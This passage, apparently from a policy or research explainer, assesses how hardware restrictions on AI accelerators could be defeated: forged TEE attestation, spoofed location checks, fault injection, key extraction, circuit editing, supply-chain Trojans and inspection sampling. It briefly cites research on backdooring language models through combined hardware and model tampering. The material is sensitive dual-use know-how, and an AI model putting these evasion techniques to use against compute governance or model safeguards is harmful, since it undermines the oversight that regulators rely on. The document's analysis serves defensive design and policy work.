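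That reasoning fails when the restriction is aimed at the owner, because the manufacturers assume that whoever has the machine will protect it from physical attack, and here that person is the attacker. A company with smuggled chips in its own building has no reason to keep interposers out. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their products' guarantees, so a regulator who relies on these products would be using them for a purpose their makers have ruled out.

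Some blockchain services already face this problem, because they accept machines from strangers. Since TEE.fail, several have begun to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only specific CPUs they know to be in one. Intel also suggests that owners identify the machines they control, so that others can judge how well those machines are protected. A regulator could keep a similar list of large cloud companies' machines. Smuggled servers wouldn't be on it, so the regulator wouldn't accept their reports, but they could still compute unless something in the chip prevented it.

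### Attacks through software alone

Some attacks on these systems don't require physical access. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP in which the server's operator leaves important memory protections inactive while the start-up checks still pass. The operator can then read and change protected virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software on AMD processors can also recover data from inside confidential virtual machines.

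Software attacks are much closer to a class break than an interposer is, because one program can run on thousands of servers without anyone opening a case. But manufacturers can often fix the flaws with firmware updates, as Gu and colleagues note about earlier attacks on Intel's and AMD's systems. An owner may refuse to install the update, but attestation reports can include the firmware version, and a regulator could reject reports from outdated machines. This check would not have stopped TEE.fail, which was tested on fully updated machines.

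### What newer GPUs protect

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, extend the protection to more of the connections between chips. On the B200 servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, the confidential mode encrypts data and commands travelling between the CPU and the GPUs, as well as traffic among the GPUs in a server. When they configured the software well, language models ran only about 1 to 3% slower. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower. A rule requiring this mode for large training runs would therefore slow honest developers' training, even if the reports were reliable.

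Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the system was secure. In June 2026 they wrote that TDX hardware can detect when someone replaces new data with old, but DDRop contradicted this three months later. They also did not test traffic between servers, which they noted is harder to handle in this mode. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, so much of its traffic passes between servers.

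Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but according to Gu and colleagues, code and data on the H100 must be readable in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. That memory is protected mainly because it sits inside the same sealed package as the processor, surrounded by dense wiring and protective layers. Someone who opens the package may well destroy the chip. The server's main memory, by contrast, sits on separate modules outside the CPU, where an interposer can reach the connection.

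Gu and colleagues also found smaller leaks in the H100's link to the CPU. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the contents of their commands, but most of the information sent with them is still readable. An attacker could alter some of it, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The protection also hid nearly all of the GPU's control settings, but when the team scanned them, 1,042 locations still returned data. Nvidia has not published what those locations do. The team found no way to use any of this to run a chip without permission, and they reported their findings to Nvidia.

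Better GPUs alone can't solve the main problem. As long as a remote checker relies on the CPU to report what the GPU is doing, a weakness in the CPU's memory also makes claims about the GPU less trustworthy.

### Which restrictions this defeats

Forged CPU reports do the most damage to claims about which workloads ran. A treaty might require developers to show that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations, with a counting program inside a confidential virtual machine signing the total. An owner who can forge the CPU's report can run a different program and sign any total the treaty allows. Usage reports have the same weakness if they depend on software in the server.

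Whether a location check survives depends on which chip answers the challenge. Suppose 1,000 servers are in Beijing, but their owner says they are in Kuala Lumpur. If the CPUs sign the replies, the owner could extract the 1,000 keys and copy them to one computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every challenge in time. If each GPU signs with a key that never leaves the GPU, the reply has to come from Beijing. Even at the speed of light, the round trip takes about 29 milliseconds, far more than the 10 milliseconds in the earlier example. The owner can delay a GPU's reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The checker also has to know which GPU should answer, or the owner could keep a few GPUs in Kuala Lumpur to answer for all the others.

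| Restriction | What the checker or chip relies on | What the server's owner can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload or usage report from the server | The CPU's attestation | Forge the report |
| Location check that the CPU answers | A key in the CPU | Answer from another place with a copied key |
| Location check that the GPU answers | A key in the GPU | Delay or block the reply |
| Firmware licence | A signature check in the GPU | Withhold updates, or try an older signed version |
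| Security blocks | Signature checks in the chip's circuits | Withhold licences, which stops the chip |
| Guarantee processor | A sealed processor beside the chip | Block its messages |

A licence check inside the chip is much harder to interfere with from the server, because the server only passes the licence to the chip, and the owner gains nothing by altering or withholding it.

The firmware licence is more exposed than the security blocks are. On the H100, the driver software on the server supplies some of the GPU's firmware at each start, and the GPU checks Nvidia's signature before running it. The owner therefore can't alter the firmware but can choose which signed version to supply. Unless the GPU refuses old versions, the owner could supply one from before the licence existed. If the record of used licences isn't protected, the owner might also restore an old copy and use the same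 licence again. The H100 can store its confidential-computing setting in a separate memory chip attached to the GPU, and a licence record in a chip like that would need its own protection.

An interposer in the server can't reach the guarantee processor's working memory if that memory is also inside the sealed enclosure. A cheaper version that kept secrets in ordinary server memory would have the weaknesses that TEE.fail and DDRop exploit.

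Even a perfect licence check can let the wrong chip run if the authoriser accepts a false report. An authoriser might renew a licence only after the server shows that it is in an approved country and running approved software. An owner with a stolen CPU key could forge that evidence and receive a genuine licence, which the chip would correctly accept. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to rely on evidence that the owner can't forge with the key, such as a timed reply from the GPU itself or an inspector's visit to the machine.

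## What can be done to the chip itself, and what stops it?

An owner who can't forge a licence or trick the authoriser into issuing one can still attack the chip that checks licences. The cheapest way is to find a mistake in the check, which takes skilled people and a computer. The most demanding attack, rewiring the finished chip with an ion beam, requires a specialised laboratory.

| Attack | What it needs | Repeated on each chip? | Main defences |
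| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a flaw in firmware or circuit design | Detailed knowledge of the design | No | Audits and proofs before sale, several different designs |
| Inducing a fault | The chip, commercial equipment, many attempts | Yes | Repeated checks, fault detectors, random timing |
| Reading a secret from power use or emissions | The chip, measuring equipment | Yes, unless chips share the secret | Storing no secret, or a different one in each chip |
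| Editing circuits | A specialised laboratory and skilled operators | Yes | Many blocks close to working circuits, a sealed enclosure |

### Mistakes in the restriction itself

A well-designed licence check can still contain mistakes and might, for example, accept the same licence twice or miss some of the operations it should count. Petrie also considers someone rewriting a workload to use only the parts of the chip that no security block controls. To rule this out, designers would have to audit the physical layout and confirm that every route for data or calculations passes through several blocks.

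Such a mistake allows a class break without anyone opening a chip. An owner who has found a way to run the chips without licences has no reason to install corrected firmware, so on smuggled chips a firmware flaw may be as permanent as a flaw in the wiring.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets its specification, can find some of these mistakes before the chip is sold. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have verified the security logic on its GPUs' small internal processors this way. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify every component under all conditions, and would start with the most critical ones.

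Repeating a faulty check across thousands of blocks doesn't help, because every copy fails in the same way. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on one chip. One design builds each nonce from the block's identity and a counter instead of using random numbers. The counter consists of antifuses, tiny switches that a high voltage closes permanently, and about 2,000 of them would cover daily licences for five years. But the high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie concedes that an attacker might be able to disable it. Each extra design guards against flaws in the others but gives the auditors more to check.

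### Faults at the right moment

Even a flawless check can give a wrong result if someone disturbs the circuit while it is running. A brief change in the supply voltage or a laser pulse can cause an error, which during a signature check may make the chip accept a licence or firmware it should reject. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage faults as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Ansari thinks well-resourced non-state groups could carry them out with equipment sold on the open market, and could also try to corrupt the counter that holds a chip's usage allowance.

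Such attempts mostly fail, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how many times it has to succeed. If one attempt in 10,000 works and the attacker can make one a second, fooling a single check would take under three hours on average. A firmware licence that makes its decision in one place would therefore offer little protection. Fooling 10,000 security blocks one after another would take more than three years, and each success would gain only a few days' allowance.

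That calculation treats the blocks as independent, but they aren't entirely, because they share the chip's power supply. One disturbance could reach many blocks at once, and if they all checked their licences at the same instant, it might defeat many of the checks together. Petrie proposes randomising the timing of the checks. Detectors in the blocks could also reset the allowance to zero when they detect a fault, and each block could keep several copies of its counter, so that corrupting one copy would achieve nothing.

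A false alarm from a detector would stop part of an honest owner's chip until a new licence arrived. An accelerator that draws hundreds of watts causes voltage dips of its own when its workload changes suddenly, and a detector could mistake one of these for an attack. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such detectors on an AI chip.

A cheaper protection is for firmware to perform important steps several times and compare the results. This slows an attack, but the decision is still made in one place.

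### Secrets that leak

A circuit's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. If one of those numbers is a secret key, an attacker who collects enough measurements may be able to work out the key. According to Ansari, this attack is also possible with commercially available tools when the circuit is small and has no special protection.

Petrie's main block contains no secret that an attacker could extract. Attestation keys are more exposed, and so are the keys that a guarantee processor uses to sign its certificates. An owner who extracted the GPUs' keys could defeat even the stronger location check in the Kuala Lumpur example, but if every chip has a different key, defeating the check on 1,000 chips would take 1,000 extractions.

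Designers can make a circuit take the same time whatever the key is, and can mix the key with random numbers so that an attacker's measurements reveal less. Both are common in smartcards and payment terminals, where Ansari finds that they take up space, power and design effort. Attackers' methods keep improving, so a protection that works when the chip goes on sale may not last as long as the chip.

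Some of Petrie's additional blocks reintroduce secret keys on the chip. To guard against quantum computers, they use AES, a standard cipher in which the chip and the authoriser share a key. Each block would have its own key, so an attacker would have to extract thousands of keys from each chip. However, the authoriser would need a copy of every key, and that collection would also be a target.

### Editing the circuits

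A focused ion beam can cut a wire on a finished chip or add a new one. Semiconductor companies use these beams to investigate failures, so the equipment and skills exist outside intelligence agencies. An attacker could use the beam to bypass a security block or lock it permanently in the "licensed" state.

Petrie argues that AI chips are now too fine to edit this way. Manufacturers make them with processes below 7 nanometres, and Petrie says their features are smaller than the resolution of most common editing tools, which use gallium ions. The paper Petrie cites for this is about the limits of ion beams on 14-nanometre chips.

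Small features probably rule out routine circuit edits with ordinary equipment, but they don't make edits physically impossible. A name like "7 nanometres" is a label for a manufacturing generation, not a measurement. On chips of the H100's generation, the most closely packed wires are roughly 30 nanometres apart from centre to centre. A good gallium beam can focus to less than 10 nanometres, although its cut is wider, and helium and neon beams are finer still. The wires in a chip's upper layers are also much coarser than those at the bottom, so designers would have to keep a block's vital connections in the lower layers to benefit from the small features. Ansari, who thinks states can edit circuits, makes no exception for the newest chips.

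The number of edits needed is a better argument. Suppose an attacker has to edit 5,000 blocks and each edit takes an hour. Editing one chip would occupy a machine day and night for about seven months. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, fewer than one chip in 100 would survive, and at $31,000 per chip the attacker would use up about $4.6 million worth of chips for each one that worked. If the risk per edit were only 0.01%, about 61% would survive. The risk is higher when the blocks are closer to working circuits.

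### How many blocks does an attacker have to defeat?

Petrie's assumption that an attacker must disable most of the blocks has a weakness, because manufacturers routinely sell accelerators with parts switched off. The processor in Nvidia's A100 has 128 main computing units, but only 108 are active in the standard product, according to Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, a November 2026 article in the German magazine ComputerBase.

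An attacker might therefore unlock a quarter of the units and leave the rest off. In the example above, that would cut the edits from 5,000 to 1,250 and raise the share of chips that survive from 0.7% to about 29%. Each surviving chip would run at a quarter of its full speed, but the attacker would still get over ten times as much computing from the same number of chips bought. To prevent this, designers would have to put many of the blocks on parts that every unit needs, such as the shared routes to memory. Petrie's example of a block that directs data packets would suit such places well.

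Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget, and the arithmetic supports this. The signature circuit needs about 36,000. Storing a 128-bit nonce takes roughly another 3,000, at about 24 transistors per bit, unless the block can reuse the signature circuit's memory. That leaves around 1,000 for everything else, including the usage counter, with no room for a fault detector or spare counters.

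This doesn't rule out the design, though, because 40,000 is an estimate, not a limit, and much larger blocks would still take up little of the chip. But larger blocks are harder to fit beside working circuits, so placement may be a bigger obstacle to the extra protection than area.

Petrie's figure for the AES blocks is harder to accept. The figure is 20 square micrometres for a leak-resistant circuit on a 40-nanometre process. That is enough for about 30 simple logic gates, but even the smallest AES circuits need well over a thousand. At a more realistic 10,000 gates, an AES block would be about as large as a main block. Ten thousand AES blocks would still fit easily, but 20,000 would take up 1% of the chip, whereas Petrie expected "tens of thousands" to take up less than that.

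### Sealing the chip in an enclosure

No physical barrier surrounds the blocks, so an attacker with the right tools can reach any of them. A tamper-responsive enclosure is meant to keep those tools away.

1. The walls contain a fine conductive mesh, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical resistance or capacitance. Drilling or cutting changes the reading. Other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage and sudden changes in temperature.
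2. When a reading goes out of range, the device responds within milliseconds, before the attacker can reach anything important.
3. A battery keeps the sensors running when the machine has no external power.

Petrie and Aarne suggest several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system at a single point.

The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects an attestation key, erasing the key is enough, because the chip can no longer sign anything. If it enforces a limit on use, erasing a key achieves little unless the chip needs that key to run. Petrie and Aarne therefore discuss ways to permanently disable the chip. Capacitors could release a damaging voltage without any change to the accelerator's own circuits, so they might suit existing designs. Thousands or millions of antifuses throughout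 the chip could disable it more thoroughly, but designers would have to include them from the start. A more experimental idea is a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it.

A less destructive option is to encrypt the firmware and erase the key when someone breaks into the chip. But if all chips use the same firmware, an attacker needs only one readable copy. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it, and the protection would then fail on every chip.

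Some enclosures need no battery because they derive their key from tiny manufacturing variations in their walls (a physically unclonable function). Damaging the walls destroys the key. Measuring the walls can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. O'Gara and colleagues describe a device that derives its key this way at start-up and then switches to active monitoring.

#### What the banks' experience shows

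Banks have used sealed devices of this kind, called hardware security modules, for decades. A module is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys and carries out operations with them, so the keys never leave it. The US standard for these devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs. Level 3 also requires a strong case, and the device must erase its keys when someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires the device to detect a break-in from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

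In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with a level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public report of anyone breaking these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. In the best-known attack on an IBM module, in 2001, Cambridge researchers extracted keys through a software flaw, leaving the case intact.

That good record comes from easier conditions. A bank wants its module to stay secure and keeps it in a guarded building, while the owner of a restricted AI chip may be the attacker and can practise on as many chips as the budget allows. The makers also publish little about how their protections work, so outsiders can't judge how much of the record is due to strong protection rather than secrecy. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

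In the earlier example, a repeated attack had to cost more than about $68,500 per chip to keep a billion-dollar project below 10,000 unlocked chips. Opening an enclosure around a single accelerator would therefore need to cost more than that. Opening one around a rack of 72 accelerators would need to cost about $4.9 million, because one break-in exposes them all.

#### Heat, repairs and false alarms

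Most research on tamper protection covers smartcards and other small, low-power chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested the existing methods on AI accelerators, which draw hundreds of watts. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to pass through the security boundary.

Designers could place a very thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, as long as the layer conducts heat well. They could also put the cooler inside the enclosure. With air cooling, the air would then have to pass through the enclosure wall, perhaps through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no opening leads to the chip. Liquid cooling leaves less room for mechanical tools because it doesn't need the large openings that air does, but it adds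 parts that can leak or fail.

Small enclosures are more practical when parts fail. For security, nobody should open an enclosure after the manufacturer has closed it, so one broken part may mean replacing everything inside. If 5% of accelerators needed repair each year, an enclosure with eight of them would have a 34% chance of at least one failure within a year. For a 72-accelerator rack like Nvidia's NVL72, the chance would be about 98%. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. This is easier in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid-like systems, where a dead chip disrupts its neighbours' connections. However, engineers could design large enclosures sooner, because they need less adapting to each type of chip.

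False alarms would be expensive if the response destroyed the chip. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every 100 years, an owner of 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year, worth $31 million. That is only 1% of the fleet's value, but it is nearly three chips a day, and the interruptions to large training runs might bother the owner more than the price of the chips. Designers could reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but that would also make attacks easier.

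The battery raises a similar problem during shipping and storage. If it runs out, the device must either treat the loss of power as an attack and disable itself, or risk being opened unnoticed while it has no power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power throughout the journey, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that owners might accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from the top. For a $31,000 accelerator, that is $310 to $620, $1,550 or $6,200. They give no price for an enclosure that could handle an AI chip's heat, so it isn't clear which of these budgets would be enough.

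A chip could also use both defences. An enclosure would make it harder to bring an ion beam or a laser near the blocks, and the blocks would still need licences if someone opened the enclosure. Petrie includes enclosures among the extra protections for the off-switch. A chip with both would cost more and take longer to develop, but an attacker would need two different kinds of expertise.

### Locks that held for years

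Restrictions on consumer hardware give some idea of how long a lock can last. According to Ernicke, hobbyists reported in 2026 that they had removed the limits on the CMP 170HX, a variant of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia introduced the card in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and limited owners to 8 of its 80 gigabytes of memory. By the summer of 2026 some had unlocked up to 64 gigabytes, and in November a developer reported reaching the full 80 on nine out of ten cards.

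The November method took one hour to two days per card, and a mistake could ruin the card, but the change was permanent. Even at two days each, 55 workbenches could modify 10,000 cards in a year. An attack that someone has to repeat on every chip can therefore still be cheap, and the $40,000 per chip in the earlier example is far from guaranteed.

The limits on Nvidia's GeForce cards for gamers seem to have lasted longer. Harper (2026), in *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs*, reported that people had lifted a limit on computing speed on three generations of these cards, the oldest from 2018, with gains of up to a factor of two.

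Five to eight years would be long enough for many purposes. Petrie and Aarne expect older chips to stop mattering for frontier AI within about four years of a new generation's launch, so a lock that held for five could outlast the period when it was most needed. But these locks mainly separated cheap products from expensive ones, and they may have lasted partly because few people had a reason to break them. The CMP 170HX became much more attractive once people wanted a lot of memory to run AI models at home. A restriction on a leading accelerator would attract well-funded attackers from the day the chip went on sale.

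## Could the chip be compromised before it is delivered?

Altering chips before delivery would save an attacker a great deal of work compared with opening them one at a time, because ordinary production copies an early change into every chip. Even thousands of security blocks offer little protection against this if they share a design, since a single change to that design affects all of them.

### From design file to data centre

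Nvidia designs its accelerators, but a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures them, and many other companies contribute along the way. At a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, an Intel engineer admitted that the industry has no standard list of the stages in this process (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*).

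A chip begins as a written description of what its circuits should do, including ready-made circuit blocks that the designer licenses from other companies. Design software turns the description into logic gates, places and connects them, and produces a layout file with the exact shape and position of everything on the chip. A mask maker then produces masks, the patterned plates that the foundry uses to print the layout onto silicon. The chips are then tested, packaged, loaded with keys and firmware, and shipped.

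| Stage | Who could change something | What the change would reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed circuit blocks | The block's supplier | Every product that contains the block |
| Design and design software | Engineers, or the software's maker | The whole product |
| Layout file and masks | Anyone with access to the file, or the mask maker | The whole product, or one batch |
| Foundry | Process engineers, or the foundry as a whole | One batch, or the whole product |
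| Testing | The testing company | Nothing new, but altered chips could pass |
| Packaging | The packaging company | One chip, or one batch |
| Loading of keys and firmware | Staff with access to the loading system | One chip, one batch, or every chip that gets the same firmware |
| Shipping | Carriers, resellers, customs officers | One server, or one consignment |

A change to a licensed block can affect the most products. Petrie expects accelerator companies to add security blocks as they already add other suppliers' blocks. That would make the restriction easier to adopt, but if several companies licensed the same block, its supplier could weaken the restriction in all their products at once.

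In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note that one person working alone with access to the layout file could swap small circuits, because the normal manufacturing process would carry the change through to the finished chips. That person could work at the foundry or intercept the file on its way there.

The foundry normally uses the same masks for every chip of a product. But Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that it could make altered copies of some masks and use them for only part of a batch. Inspectors who examined a few chips might then see only unaltered ones.

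After packaging, an attacker can no longer change the circuits this way, but can still interfere with what the chip stores. Someone who copied the private attestation keys as they were loaded could later sign false statements for those chips. Petrie's main off-switch design is less exposed at this stage because its public key is part of the wiring, but someone could replace that key or add another earlier, in the layout or masks.

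An attacker can usually reach only particular shipments in transit. That access is enough to fit an interposer to a server's memory, but not to weaken every unit of a product.

### Unlocking chips or turning the restriction against their owners

Petrie warns that a hidden change could let an attacker circumvent or misuse the security blocks. The attacker might disable the restriction by making the blocks accept a second public key or by stopping their counters from falling. This helps someone who wants to compute without permission, but only if they can get the altered chips.

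An attacker might abuse the restriction by altering chips so that they halt on a secret signal, or so that they hide stolen data in the messages that carry nonces. The altered chips would then have to reach honest owners. The restriction makes this sabotage easier because it already includes circuits that can stop the chip and a channel for reaching those circuits from outside.

Unlocking chips helps a frontier project only if it gets roughly 10,000 of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model from a protected system. Sabotage may also take only a few chips, because the accelerators in a large training run work in step and stopping a few can interrupt the whole run until the owner replaces them.

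### How small a hardware Trojan can be

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture. It often has a payload, which does the damage, and a trigger, which activates the payload when a rare event occurs. Ordinary testing is nearly useless for finding a Trojan with a rare trigger. For example, if a signature-checking circuit has been altered to accept a second public key, a tester could discover this only by presenting a signature made with the matching private key, which the attacker keeps.

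Some Trojans alter existing transistors instead of adding circuitry. Manufacturers treat silicon with traces of other elements, called dopants, to control how it conducts electricity. In 2013 Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors could hold their outputs constant without changing the wiring, so the chip looked normal in ordinary images. They devised such a change for the design of an Intel random number generator. It reduced the unpredictable part of each number from 128 bits to 32, and the generator still passed its own self-test.

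A similar change would weaken the random nonces in Petrie's off-switch. If only 32 bits were unpredictable, there would be about 4.3 billion possible nonces. An owner of 1,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would collect 3.65 billion licences in a year if every block received one a day. If all the blocks drew from the same set of nonces, the owner could then answer about 57% of new requests with old licences. Petrie's counter-based blocks would not have this weakness.

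Dopant Trojans are hard to see, but testing the finished chip may still reveal them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) considers them detectable this way because they are simple and give the attacker little control over when they act. For example, if a tester collected one weakened nonce from every block on 20 chips, there would be about a 99% chance of at least one repeat among the 200,000 nonces. Properly random 128-bit nonces would practically never repeat.

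The A2 Trojan, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues presented in 2016, is harder to find because it has a trigger. They added a tiny capacitor, a component that stores charge, to a processor's layout. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches, but the charge then leaks away. Normal programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but an attacker can write a program that switches it often enough. The full capacitor then changes a bit that gives the program complete control of the processor. The team had a working chip manufactured with this Trojan. Trippel and colleagues called A2 the stealthiest and most controllable attack of its kind to date.

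The A2 attack works because chips have gaps between their circuits where an attacker can add parts. To make this harder, designers can fill the gaps and crowd the wiring around important circuits. Trippel and colleagues examined more than 60 layouts of three circuits, some of them protected in these ways. They found that the protected layouts still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a Trojan.

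In a later contest, four teams with 23 designers in total used tools and rules for a modern 7-nanometre process to try to protect layouts against three attackers. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best-optimised layouts left some openings for attack. Both studies worked with layouts and did not manufacture the altered chips. They suggest that crowding a layout makes a foundry attack slower and more awkward. The slowdown matters because manufacturing usually takes about three months and a long delay would look suspicious.

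### Has it happened?

Confirmed cases of chips being compromised before delivery are rare. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips and secure boot modules, but acknowledges that incidents involving AI accelerators have not been widespread. The best-known military example is disputed. In 2012, researchers in Britain reported a hidden way to access a programmable chip from the US company Actel. The manufacturer described it as an internal test function, and nobody showed that a foundry had added it.

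Interference during shipping is better documented. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed implants and sent it on.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few buyers have the equipment to look for a Trojan and a good one stays hidden. It may also mean that attackers have easier options, such as software flaws. Research on the threat now covers language models. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a supplier hides one part of a backdoor in the accelerator and the other in the model.

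### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to find a change is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare the images with the layout file. Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four real chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations. A red team made ten changes per chip, and a blue team had to find them without being told where they were.

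The red team changed the chips' layout files so that they no longer matched the real chips, rather than manufacturing altered chips. The changes made four cells on each chip look like additions and six look like replacements. A cell is a small standard circuit that performs one simple function, and the four chips had about 3.4 million in total.

The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible. It then took thousands of images with an electron microscope, joined them and used software to compare every cell with the layout.

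| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Area examined | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where it found only half of the replacements. It found every added cell, which is encouraging because a hidden trigger usually needs extra parts. But Puschner and colleagues placed their changes at random, and a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see.

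### Changes that look like the original

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out whether the misses came from blurry pictures, which better microscopes could fix, or from the cells themselves. For each type of cell, they combined 50 images to remove noise and mapped the vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They then compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions.

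The researchers found five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip whose patterns of vias were identical. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other, so the researchers called them "invisible inversions". Swapping one cell for the other can change a "no" to a "yes" without moving a wire.

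To show what this could do, the team altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. An attacker could then bypass secure boot or read secret keys. The researchers checked the unaltered designs in simulation but did not manufacture the altered ones. The Trojan is always active, so a test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. A stealthier version would need many more changes.

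The same paper describes a new detection method that found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 contest, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because of bright spots in the images. Sharper images do not help detect the invisible inversions, because the two patterns are identical. Imaging that reveals dopants could distinguish some of them, but it would be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

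Designers can remedy this, if they act in time, by telling their software not to use the nine cell types in the five pairs. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but the design would contain no lookalike for it to replace. In the team's 28-nanometre design, this restriction increased the area by only 0.013% and power use by only 0.022%.

#### What this means for current AI chips

Accelerators like the H100 have much finer features than any chip in these studies. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as features shrink, but their evidence is thin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between cells was 0.35 at 90 nanometres and 0.37 at both 65 and 40, then rose to 0.50 at 28, so the trend depends on a single step between two sets of cells. Nobody has published a comparable test on a current accelerator.

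The chip's size is a more certain obstacle to imaging it. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, and the 28-nanometre images covered only about one square millimetre in 36 hours. At that speed, a single microscope would need roughly three and a half years to photograph one H100, and longer at the higher magnification that smaller features require. Faster industrial microscopes could shorten this a great deal, and several could share the work.

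Inspectors could save time by photographing only the security blocks. If the blocks occupied 0.5% of the H100's area, this would take about six days at the same speed. But the inspectors would miss a change elsewhere on the chip that let data bypass the blocks.

Inspectors could check every chip if the method didn't destroy it. Ashok and colleagues placed a diamond sensor on a programmable chip to map the magnetic fields from its currents, and trained software to recognise unusual patterns. They detected Trojans whose trigger made up as little as 0.5% of the circuit. On an 80-billion-transistor chip, 0.5% would be 400 million transistors, as many as in all 10,000 of Petrie's blocks and far more than in an A2-style Trojan.

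### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Since detailed imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can check only a sample. Their chance of catching a change is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f × d)<sup>n</sup>

If someone has altered a share f of the chips, and inspecting an altered chip reveals the change with probability d, then each inspection has an f × d chance of finding an alteration. The chance that all n inspections find nothing is (1 − f × d)<sup>n</sup>.

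Suppose an attacker alters 10,000 chips out of a million, so that f, the fraction altered, is 1%. If inspection is perfect, inspecting 299 chips gives a 95% chance of catching the change. If each inspection is 90% reliable, inspectors need to check 332 chips for the same chance.

| Share of chips altered (f) | Reliability of each inspection (d) | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
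| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 332 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |
| Any | 0 | No number is enough |

Even a mediocre inspection soon catches a visible change made to every chip, so an attacker has reason to alter only a small batch or to make changes that inspectors can't see.

The last row includes invisible inversions, if the designers haven't excluded the lookalike cells, and Trojans in the original design. Imaging misses these Trojans because it compares the chip with its layout file, and a Trojan that an engineer or supplier added during design is present in both. The two imaging studies assume that the design itself is clean.

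The formula also treats every inspection as an independent attempt, which can be misleading. A reliability of 0.9 might mean that each inspection has a 10% chance of missing the change, or that there is a 10% chance the method can never detect this change. In the second case, inspecting 332 chips would give only an 87% chance of catching it, and a larger sample could never raise this above 90%.

Imaging time is a bigger obstacle than the price of the chips. At $31,000 each, destroying 299 chips from a batch of one million would cost about $9 million, compared with $31 billion for the whole batch. Photographing all 299 in full at the 2023 speed would take one microscope more than 1,000 years. If inspectors had to examine only a guarantee processor measuring 10 square millimetres, 13 microscopes could photograph 299 of them in a year. Designers could also make this processor with an older process,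 since it has less computing to do than the accelerator, and imaging works better on the larger features.

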